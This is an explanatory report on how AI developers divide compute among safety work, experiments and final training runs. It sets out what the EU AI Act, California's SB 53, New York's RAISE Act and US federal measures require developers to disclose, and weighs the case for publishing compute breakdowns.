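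Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is better evidence of a percentage than the testimony about OpenAI, because Anthropic has its own records and states the period and what the 6% is a share of. The estimate is still self-reported, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

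These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic gives safety three to six times as large a share of compute as OpenAI did. Anthropic's 6% leaves out compute for serving customers, while OpenAI's 1–2% was a share of the whole company's compute. If research and development took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as press reports suggest it did in 2025, safety's share of the total would be 3.6%. The Anthropic figure also covers safety work in general, whereas the OpenAI figure covers one team.

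The share of compute that goes to safety is also a poor guide to the amount. Anthropic's compute expense averaged about $750 million a week in the third quarter of 2026. If 3.6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $27 million a week on safety compute. That is between a fifth and two-fifths of what 1–2% of OpenAI's compute would have cost for all of 2024.

One week may not be typical either. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute, and then a large training run ends and leaves 20 units idle. Safety's share of the compute in use rises to 7.5%, though the safety researchers' work hasn't changed.

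### Why safety's share is hard to define

Some compute is easy to classify as safety work or not. Testing whether a monitor can catch a deceptive model is safety work, and searching for a better learning rate normally isn't. Post-training is harder to classify because one run can teach a model to solve more problems, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Each weight update can reflect examples of all three, so the job log has only one total of GPU-hours for the run.

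Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research and development. Dedicated safety research takes 4, and a post-training run in which a tenth of the examples concern harmful requests takes 20. Safety's share is 4% if the developer counts none of that run as safety work, 6% if it counts a tenth of it, and 24% if it counts all of it. Dividing the run by examples is also debatable, because some examples serve more than one purpose. Teaching the model to answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous makes it more useful, but also helps define what it should refuse.

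Developers have classified reinforcement learning from human feedback differently. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed it among its "current techniques for aligning AI". The developer Writer groups it with domain fine-tuning, separate from its lines for safety auditing and red-teaming. Reclassifying this work could change the share of compute a company attributes to safety more than any new research project would.

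Some work makes AI systems both safer and more capable. Two proposals for slowing AI development count it as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, include any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. They would rather classify some harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape a limit, because companies would have a reason to relabel their capabilities work.

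This makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it gives a low estimate of safety effort. In the example above, the developer's safety share would be 4%, no matter how much the post-training run improved the model's safety. A company trying to show that it had met a pledge would have the opposite incentive, and could reach 24% without running any new experiments. EconoTimes does not explain how Anthropic treated mixed work in its 6% figure.

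Dean and Larsen list misuse classifiers, which check customers' requests, separately from both research and serving. These classifiers protect the public, but their compute grows with the number of requests. If a company counted them as safety work, its safety compute would rise whenever its product became more popular, even if it did no more research.

The overlap between safety and capabilities also affects whether reserving a fixed share of compute for safety would work. The economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In one version, the developer takes extra safety compute from customers and uses more of it early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best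 rule tested that also cuts capability research. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Among the rules with constant shares, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities.

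## What current rules require developers to report

Anthropic published its 6% figure by choice. None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to publish how it divides its compute. Most of them use compute as a threshold, giving a developer extra obligations if training a model took more than a set number of FLOP. Applying a threshold requires only one number per model, accurate enough to show whether the model exceeds it. A public breakdown would require a total that includes experiments, divided into defined categories.

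### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. They do not have to publish any of this, but they must publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from providing this documentation, unless their model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

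Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The EU Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* sets out how precise each figure must be and who may see it:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Training time | calendar days and chip-days, one significant figure | a range, such as 1–3 months | nothing |
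| Training energy | megawatt-hours, two significant figures | same | nothing |
| Stages of training | description in words | same | nothing |

The form has no entry for experiments and doesn't split compute by stage. The AI Office could learn that a developer used reinforcement learning after pre-training, but not how much compute each stage used. It could compare the FLOP with the chip-days to roughly estimate how fully the chips were used. The same calculation makes Writer's final run look implausibly fast.

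Annex XI also covers "other relevant details related to the training", which could be read to include a breakdown, but if a company uses the form, the AI Office can request only the items on it that are strictly necessary for the office's work. Confidentiality and trade secret rules protect whatever the office receives.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The form does not entitle the company to see that compute figure, so the company may have to estimate it.

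#### Notifying the Commission

Developers of the largest models must also notify the European Commission about them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate this total before the main pre-training run begins. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and describing how they made it.

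The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so if a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list suggests that a model crossed the threshold, but the Commission can also add models for other reasons.

The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes amendments that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

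### What counts towards the EU total

The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They also give examples of what to include and exclude:

| Use of compute | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's weights | yes |
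| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | no |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic data experiments that fail | no |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning | no |
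| Hyperparameter and data-mixture trials | not mentioned, probably no |

Generating synthetic data can bring a model's total compute above the notification threshold. If training takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating private data for it takes another 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the developer must notify the Commission even though training alone stayed below the threshold. Generating answers during reinforcement learning should presumably count too, since the model is producing private data for its own training.

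#### Hyperparameter and data-mixture trials

The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Most hyperparameter trials seem to fit this, since engineers keep the best settings and discard the models. The Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pre-training run, which may follow smaller experimental runs.

Whether a trial run counts can depend on whether it was merged. In Olmo 3's fine-tuning sweep, the two runs that the team merged would count, and the other two probably would not. Morrison and colleagues separated final runs from experiments in the same way.

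The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" is harder to apply when software makes the choice, as when DoReMi uses two small models to set the data proportions. A developer could argue that these models' weights never enter the final model, while a regulator could reply that no human learned anything and the general rule applies. The small models added only 8% to the large model's compute, so this disagreement would rarely matter within a 30% margin. It could matter more for a developer that lets AI agents design and interpret thousands of larger experiments.

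The Commission's reason for counting discarded synthetic samples could also apply to discarded trials. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count because the developer needed them to find the 10. A developer that tests 64 combinations of settings likewise needs all 64 runs to find the best one. However, the chosen samples go into the training data, while a trial only helps the developer choose settings.

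#### Distillation

Excluding teacher models could leave out a large part of the compute used to develop a model. In the earlier example with ten specialist teachers, the EU total would be about 102 units of compute, although the developer used 132. If the developer merged the teachers' weights into the final model instead of distilling their outputs, all of the compute used to train the teachers would count.

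Epoch AI argues that compute totals have become a weaker guide to capability for this reason. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so rules about the rest mattered less than they do now. The guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but they leave out the compute used to train teacher models and reward models.

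The Commission has not yet adopted a common method for measuring compute, so companies describe their own in the documentation form. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs.

### California and New York

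California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded runs or hyperparameter searches. A developer could reasonably take it to cover only the final run, so the same model could have a higher total under EU rules than under California's.

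Before or when it releases a frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report gives:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any restrictions on them

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and a framework for managing those risks. They send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include a compute figure. At most, readers can infer that a model used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and even that is uncertain because a developer may voluntarily publish the same information for a smaller model.

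California may revise its compute threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets the definition. Outsiders cannot easily do this now because compute thresholds in both Europe and California depend entirely on what developers report about themselves, as the forum post *FLOP Around and Find Out* points out.

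New York's RAISE Act will add little information about compute. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment's text, from the New York State Senate, has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and the same list of what counts towards it. The law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

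The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The required transparency report matches California's, so it contains no compute figure either.

Large developers must also file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services. It covers the company's identity, contact details and, for private companies, ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The state can make further rules under the Act, which could in principle require more detailed reporting.

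### Federal bills, orders and the voluntary framework

A bill in Congress comes closest to requiring developers to publish compute figures in the United States. Representative Don Beyer introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the House, which referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write transparency rules for foundation models within a year. The rules would have to cover "the computational power used to train and operate a foundation model".

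That phrase leaves the most important choices to the FTC. "Train" could mean the final run alone or include experiments. "Operate" could include the compute used to serve customers, which the EU form covers only through a benchmark of how much compute a sample task takes. The FTC would also decide which information developers must publish and which they would give only to the agency. The bill does not mention a breakdown of compute by activity or by team, which the transparency index covers in a voluntary question.

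The bill would cover more models than the state laws do. A model with more than 10 million monthly users would qualify even if its training took less than 10²⁶ operations, although fully open-source models would be exempt. California lets developers redact trade secrets from their published documents. The bill allows redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, but does not list trade secrets as a separate reason, so developers might find it harder to withhold a compute figure under the bill.

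Congress had considered an earlier version of the bill. Wan and colleagues say the first edition of their index, from 2023, influenced that bill and the EU's transparency requirements for general-purpose models.

#### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies were to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results to the government rather than publicly.

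The order also called for owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. It covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The reported total would include the capacity available for experiments, but it would not show how much of it the company used or what for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

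#### The 2026 framework

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participating companies provide compute figures, and the framework has not produced a public breakdown of how they divide compute.

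### The industry's own guidance

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends ways to calculate the total training compute to compare with a threshold, but does not commit members to publishing the result.

The Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Both also leave out recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

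The Forum is more explicit about experiments, and recommends leaving out the compute used for all discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not directly include information from them. This would exclude nearly all the trials, ablations and failed runs that make up experimental compute. The guidance does not cover synthetic data, so two members could follow it and still report different totals for the same model.

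Developers may also simplify the calculation, for example by ignoring small parts of the model, if this changes the total by less than 5%. This limit is much tighter than the Commission's 30%, but it doesn't apply to the overall accuracy of the estimate. The Forum also describes a hardware-based method, which it suggests companies may use for a first assessment. Unlike the Commission's hardware formula, this method multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilization. For Olmo 3's pre-training, which averaged 33% utilization, it would give three times the true figure.

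When several versions of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends reporting only the best one in each period, such as six months. This saves developers from assessing every minor variant, but it would also leave out the compute used to post-train the other versions, even if the developer released them.

### One developer under each set of rules

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to build a model, and the final run takes a tenth of it:

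| Work | FLOP | Share | In the EU total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% | yes |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5% | yes |
| Data-mixture trials | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25% | probably not |
| Hyperparameter search | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 15% | probably not |
| Other ablations, failed runs and unreleased models | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 40% | no |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5% | no |
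| Total | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% | |

The next table shows what the developer would have to report about this compute.

| Rules | Compute figure | Who receives it | Experiments or breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | no |
| EU AI Act, documentation on request | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | AI Office (national authorities see only 10²⁵) | no |
| California's SB 53 | none | nobody | no |
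| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | none | nobody | no |
| 2026 House bill, if enacted | depends on FTC rules | FTC, possibly the public | not specified |
| 2023 executive order, revoked | none for the model, cluster capacity if large enough | federal government | no |
| Voluntary federal framework | not public | federal government | not public |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | 2.0 or 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | no reporting duty | no |

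The state laws would not apply, because the final run is well below 10²⁶ FLOP even though the whole project is above it. If every number in the example were ten times larger, the developer would have to publish transparency reports in both states. The public would learn that the model had probably crossed the threshold, but not by how much.

The developer would report 15% of its development compute to the Commission. If the Commission decided that data-mixture trials and hyperparameter searches also contribute to capabilities, the reported figure would rise nearly fourfold, to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer's obligations would stay the same, because both figures exceed the 10²⁵ threshold.

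Even the compute used for synthetic data would be hard to identify within the EU figure. The Commission might estimate the final run at 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's size and training tokens, then subtract it from the reported 3.0 × 10²⁵. With a 30% margin of error on the reported total, the synthetic data could have taken between 0.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose a second developer copies the recipe and uses the same compute for the final run and synthetic data, but only 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for everything else. The final run would be 57% of its development compute, compared with 10% for the first developer, yet both would report 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commission.

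This result is sensible for a threshold. The two models had the same final training and may be equally capable, so a rule aimed at risky capabilities should probably treat them alike. Counting all development compute would put the first model above California's threshold and leave the second far below it. But the difference of 1.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP between the two projects is the most important figure for informing the public about how AI developers use compute, and neither developer would have to report it.

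## Arguments for and against publishing the breakdown

No major rule requires developers to publish how they divide their compute, so the few that have done so did it voluntarily. Whether the rest should follow depends partly on how much detail they would give. A split between final training runs and experiments is enough to answer some questions, but others require a separate figure for safety work or for AI agents, and each extra category reveals more to rivals.

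### Correcting cost and environmental figures

Published figures for a model's cost or emissions often cover only the final training run. A reader who saw only DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, for example, could mistake it for the total cost of developing the model.

Emissions figures can also leave out experiments. Meta's model card for Llama 4, quoted by Wan and colleagues, gives 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for training. That figure is based on the GPU time needed to train each model, which appears to exclude experiments. If Meta used as much compute on experiments, relative to its final runs, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, the total would be about 3,200 tons. At Olmo 3's ratio, it would be about 11,000 tons.

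The environmental argument is a good one for publishing a total that includes experiments, but a weaker one for publishing detailed shares. Environmental damage depends on how much energy a project used, not on whether the energy went to data mixing or hyperparameter search. A company could publish its total energy use and keep the rest private. Readers would still need to know what the total covered, and a simple way to show this is to report final runs and experiments separately. More detailed categories mainly help people who want to know where a developer could save energy.

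Even a complete total can mislead if the developer chooses a convenient measure. For example, Meta reports "market-based" emissions of zero because it matches its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Including experiments in the total would presumably leave that figure at zero, so energy use is a better basis for comparison.

Most companies have published no environmental figures to correct. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of the transparency index by four of its authors, reports that ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their models. Some companies publish the impact of an average request to a model, but Wan and colleagues point out that this leaves out training, and that outsiders cannot scale it up without knowing how many requests the company serves.

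### Judging how cheaply others could copy a result

Denain and Wu argue that if most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns what works could get the same result with a fraction of the compute. This matters, for example, to a government that restricts chip exports, because it needs to know how much compute a competitor would need to catch up.

The argument assumes that the follower can skip many of the leader's experiments but still has to repeat the final run. Its cost is then

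follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = s + (1 − k)(1 − s)

where s is the final run's share of the leader's cost and k is the fraction of experiments that the follower can skip.

| Final run's share of leader's cost | Follower skips half the experiments | Follower skips 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 19% |
| 40% | 70% | 46% |

A published breakdown would show the final run's share of the cost (s) but not how much the follower can learn (k), which matters just as much. When s is 10%, the follower could pay anywhere from 19% to 55% of what the leader paid, depending on k. The comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did not show how large k is.

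Knowing s would still help policymakers, because it sets a minimum for a follower that has to repeat the whole final run. They don't have even that minimum for most leading models. But they should not treat it as firm, because a follower that uses distillation may need a much smaller final run.

### Checking promises about safety work

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's 20% pledge and had to rely on insiders, who said the Superalignment team had received far less. Publishing the actual share could have revealed any shortfall earlier, or shown that the insiders were wrong, as long as the pledge and the published figure used the same total, period and definition of safety work.

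A developer could change its reported safety share by changing what it counts as safety. In the earlier example of a mixed post-training run, it could report 4% or 24% for the same work, enough of a difference to make a broken 20% pledge look kept. However, if a company published its definition with the figure, employees and outside researchers would have something specific to dispute, whereas OpenAI's critics had no official figure to challenge.

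Many breakdowns would not help anyone check safety promises. IBM's breakdown has no safety category, and neither does the list of compute categories that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They suggest comparing progress in safety and capabilities research by testing AI systems on both kinds of task and surveying staff.

### Tracking research that AI systems run

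Developers are handing more of their research to AI systems, and some researchers want them to report how much compute that work uses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised it and approved the result.

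Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of this trend, two of which concern compute. The first is the amount of compute that a company uses for each of seven activities:

- pre-training
- mid-training
- post-training
- evaluation
- experiments
- internal inference, which means running models for the company's own use, such as coding and research agents
- serving customers

More internal inference could mean that AI is doing more of the research, or just that the company has grown. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing it with the compute used to serve customers. Suppose a company uses 5 units of compute for its own agents and 50 for customers. If both triple, growth could explain the change. If compute for agents triples to 15 but compute for customers rises only to 60, the ratio goes from 10% to 25%, which suggests more automation.

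The second measure is compute's share of research spending:

compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Compute's share of a company's spending should rise as AI systems take over work that people used to do, but it can also rise for other reasons. If a company spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on staff and everything else, the share is 80%. If chip prices then double, it rises to 89% with no change in how the company does research.

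Chan and colleagues consider both the split of compute by activity and the spending share fairly easy to collect. They rate the split as highly sensitive and the spending share as moderately sensitive. They recommend that companies track both and that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published data on automated research. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic reported on AI's role in development, its staff's ability to oversee AI agents, and the resources used. OpenAI's measures included the pace of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents, and how often people had to intervene. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's account as "unusually granular", but Bodkin and colleagues list no compute split among OpenAI's measures. They note that neither company has said what level of any measure would lead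 it to limit automation.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed capping the compute used for capabilities research and requiring a delay before a company can use a new model for AI research, according to Bodkin and colleagues. To enforce the cap, a regulator would need to know how much compute each company uses for each activity, but companies could report those figures confidentially.

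Compute is an imperfect measure of automation because a split by activity does not show whether a person or an agent started each job. If an agent uses 1 GPU-hour to design an experiment that takes 100, those 100 GPU-hours count as experiments, just as they would if a person had designed it. Models also become more efficient, so agents could do more research without using more compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the efficiency problem and recommend using several measures together.

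A compute figure also cannot show whether people understand the research that agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this by having independent auditors question the responsible staff, who would have to answer without using AI.

### Informing investors, smaller developers and academics

Wan and colleagues argue that market participants need to know what models cost to judge whether developers can earn the money back. Suppose a model brings in $300 million after serving costs, its final training run cost $100 million, and the experiments cost another $400 million. Someone who knew only the cost of the final run would think the developer had made $200 million, when it had lost $200 million. Whether the next model will also lose money depends partly on how many of those experiments the developer has to repeat.

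Investors may find it more useful to know how compute is split between research and serving customers, which is missing even from coverage of Anthropic's and SpaceX's filings. Dividing research compute further would add less, though separating final runs from experiments would show how much a company spends on work that may never reach a product.

Smaller developers could use published splits to plan their budgets. In the openly documented projects, total compute ranged from 1.6 to more than 25 times the compute of the final runs, so a team that budgets only for the final run could easily run out of money. These projects already provide more detail than a company's percentages would. For a small developer, the most useful new figures would come from others building similar models at a similar scale, not from the largest companies.

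Academics have a stronger need for data from large companies. Anyone estimating the industry's energy use from published figures for final training runs has to scale them up using a multiplier from a small project, and those multipliers vary widely. Even a few rough breakdowns from large developers would narrow the range.

### What rivals could learn

Google gives the most specific defence of secrecy among the developers that Wan and colleagues quote. It says that exact FLOP and parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with details of the architecture and training data. It adds that attackers could use the same details for reverse engineering, which might expose security vulnerabilities.

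Google is right that outsiders can combine such figures. A rival who knows the FLOP of a pre-training run and the model's active parameters can work out the number of training tokens.

Rivals could make this calculation only if they combined the percentage with an estimate of the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use for research and serving. If a rival believed that a developer had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for research, a published share of 40% for reinforcement learning would imply about 200,000 for that purpose. The result would be rough because such estimates have wide ranges.

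Changes in the shares over time could reveal more than any single split. If quarterly figures from OpenAI had shown a sharp rise in reinforcement learning's share of compute before it released o1 in 2024, rivals could have inferred that OpenAI had found something worth scaling up. They could then have started looking for it months earlier.

This is the best argument for secrecy, but it applies mainly to figures published before a model's release. Once o1 was available, everyone could see that reasoning models worked, so rivals would have learned much less from a percentage published a year later.

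#### Hostile states

Governments that want to catch up despite having fewer advanced chips might also waste less compute if they knew how the leading developers divided theirs.

However, a leader's best split may be a poor guide for a follower that can skip much of the leader's exploration. A state that copied the percentages could put too much compute into experiments. Chinese developers also have their own experience, and DeepSeek has published the split between pre-training and post-training for its final runs.

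Leading companies already publish general information about other sensitive subjects. Google and Anthropic, for example, both earned the index's point for disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. The same could be true of a rounded compute split, though this argument would not justify publishing exact FLOP and parameter counts.

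#### Whether IBM's example applies to frontier developers

IBM's percentages probably gave its rivals little they could use. The rivals learned that "data mixture" took 37% of IBM's compute, but not which datasets IBM compared or which mixture worked best. The figures were also old when they appeared in December 2025, since they describe a model from 2024.

IBM had less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models) because it releases its models' weights and describes its methods in technical papers. It also gains more from openness because it sells to businesses and advertises that "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust." Customers who build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they have reason to ask how the developer made it.

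A frontier developer runs experiments at a scale few others can afford, so how it divides compute may reveal results that rivals could not get themselves. Those rivals also have enough chips to act on those results quickly. The lack of visible harm to IBM is therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer could publish its breakdown safely. Any harm to IBM might also be hidden, because a competitor that had used its figures would have no reason to announce it.

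Writer published a six-way split even though it keeps its weights closed, so a developer can disclose its compute allocation without releasing its model. But Writer is far smaller than the leading companies. Anthropic, a frontier developer, published its 6% estimate for safety within about two months of the week it covered. A safety share probably reveals less about the next model than a split between pre-training and reinforcement learning would, but Anthropic's decision shows that at least one leading company considers some allocation figures safe to publish.

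IBM's example therefore supports asking frontier developers for a few rounded percentages after a model's release. It provides little evidence about the risk of publishing a detailed split every quarter while models are still in development.

### Comparability and relabelling

Two companies' percentages can be impossible to compare if the companies use different categories. IBM's and Writer's pre-training categories, for example, may not cover the same work. Chan and colleagues warn that differences in how companies organise research could make their compute splits hard to compare. Google cites a related problem, the lack of a standard method across the industry, as its reason for withholding environmental data.

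These are good reasons not to rank companies by their percentages but weaker reasons not to publish them, because readers could still follow one company over time if it kept its categories the same. Common definitions are also possible. Chan and colleagues point out that tax rules already provide standard definitions for research spending that could make companies easier to compare.

Deliberate relabelling is harder to deal with, because the same company may want to make one share look larger and another smaller. It could count ordinary post-training as safety work to look responsible. It could also understate how much research AI systems do. Chan and colleagues think companies might do this because they fear government intervention. If outsiders rewarded a high safety share, a company could raise its share by running its safety experiments inefficiently.

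An unchecked figure could give the public false confidence, which may be worse than no figure. But publication makes errors easier to find. Readers can spot the conflicts in Writer's answers only because Writer published enough numbers to compare. Outside evaluators could look deeper, and Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

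### The cost of reporting

One company told the index team that it was too busy to prepare a report. Companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could ask for up to two more weeks. They often had to gather information from several teams and approve its release.

A compute split is only one of those questions, and developers probably already have most of the data. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to track compute closely because these companies have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead for large runs. The main work would be sorting jobs into categories, which Chan and colleagues suggest software could do when staff submit each job.

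Developers would not need to classify every small job by hand if, as in Moshi's logs, a few hundred large runs used most of the compute. Reconstructing old records would take more effort, especially if nobody noted what each run was for. Reporting would also be a greater burden for a small developer, which might need as much time to set up a system as a company with a thousand times its compute.

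### What a compute share says about effort and results

Some valuable work, such as red-teaming, can need many people but little compute. A team's low share of compute may therefore reflect the kind of work it does rather than how much the company values that work.

A team's share can also fall because it becomes more efficient. Suppose a safety team uses 6 of a company's 100 units of compute, then finds a way to get the same results with half as much. If nothing else changes, its share drops to about 3%. A reader looking only at the percentage could mistake this for a cutback in safety work.

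This is a reason to publish other figures alongside the share, such as the absolute amount of compute and the number of staff. Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers by team, which would help distinguish a neglected team from one that needs few chips. Both figures would help answer the simpler questions critics often have, such as whether a company provided the resources it had promised, though neither would show whether the research was good.

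### Why disclosure is rare

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies which invest heavily in compute may see it as a "core competitive differentiator" and deliberately keep the details secret. Anthropic's statements fit this explanation. For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, the company says the information is proprietary and that it is protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

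Only half as many companies submitted reports to the index as the year before. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and 01.AI all declined. One company said it was too busy, another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The last reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

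Some companies also disclose less than they used to. Chan and colleagues say that many leading developers stopped publishing their pre-training compute in 2024. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in the 2024 index but named no provider in 2025.

The developers that appear to use the most compute disclose the least about it. They may have the most to lose from disclosure, since their experiments are the hardest for others to repeat. They may also face less pressure to be open, because customers will buy a leading model without knowing how its developer made it. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

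Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in disclosure to company choice, because IBM earned every point for describing how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Choice clearly matters among smaller developers. But none of the largest developers scored well on compute, so competition is still a plausible explanation for why they disclose so little about it.

A developer that is the only one to publish its compute split gives information to its rivals and gets none back, while most of the benefits go to the public. Stanford HAI's summary argues that topics companies have been opaque about for years are "ripe for policy intervention". Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, never replied to the index team but disclosed its R&D compute spending when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which suggests that formal requirements can succeed where requests fail. A rule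 covering every large developer would give each company its rivals' figures in exchange for its own, but developers in countries without such a rule could read those figures and publish nothing.

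## How a breakdown could be reported and checked

Even a rule that covered every large developer would produce figures nobody could compare if each company chose its own total and categories. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a common method. They wrote it to stop developers from understating a model's compute to stay below a legal threshold, but much of it also suits a public breakdown. They would count everything the developer spends on building the system, including the discarded versions that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out. For each activity in data work, training or testing, the developer would give a regulator:

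- a description of the activity and its purpose
- any use of openly available resources
- whether its only purpose was to reduce risk
- the reasons for any estimates
- the calculation, and the resulting cost and compute

### What the form should contain

A reporting form should begin with the total compute, its unit, the dates it covers and the models it produced. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across model releases, quotes the transparency index's rule for reporting how long a model took to build. Under the rule, a company does not have to split the time into phases, but it should make clear whether the figure covers training alone or also evaluation and red-teaming. The form should likewise make clear which of these activities the compute total covers, and give the date of the first job included.

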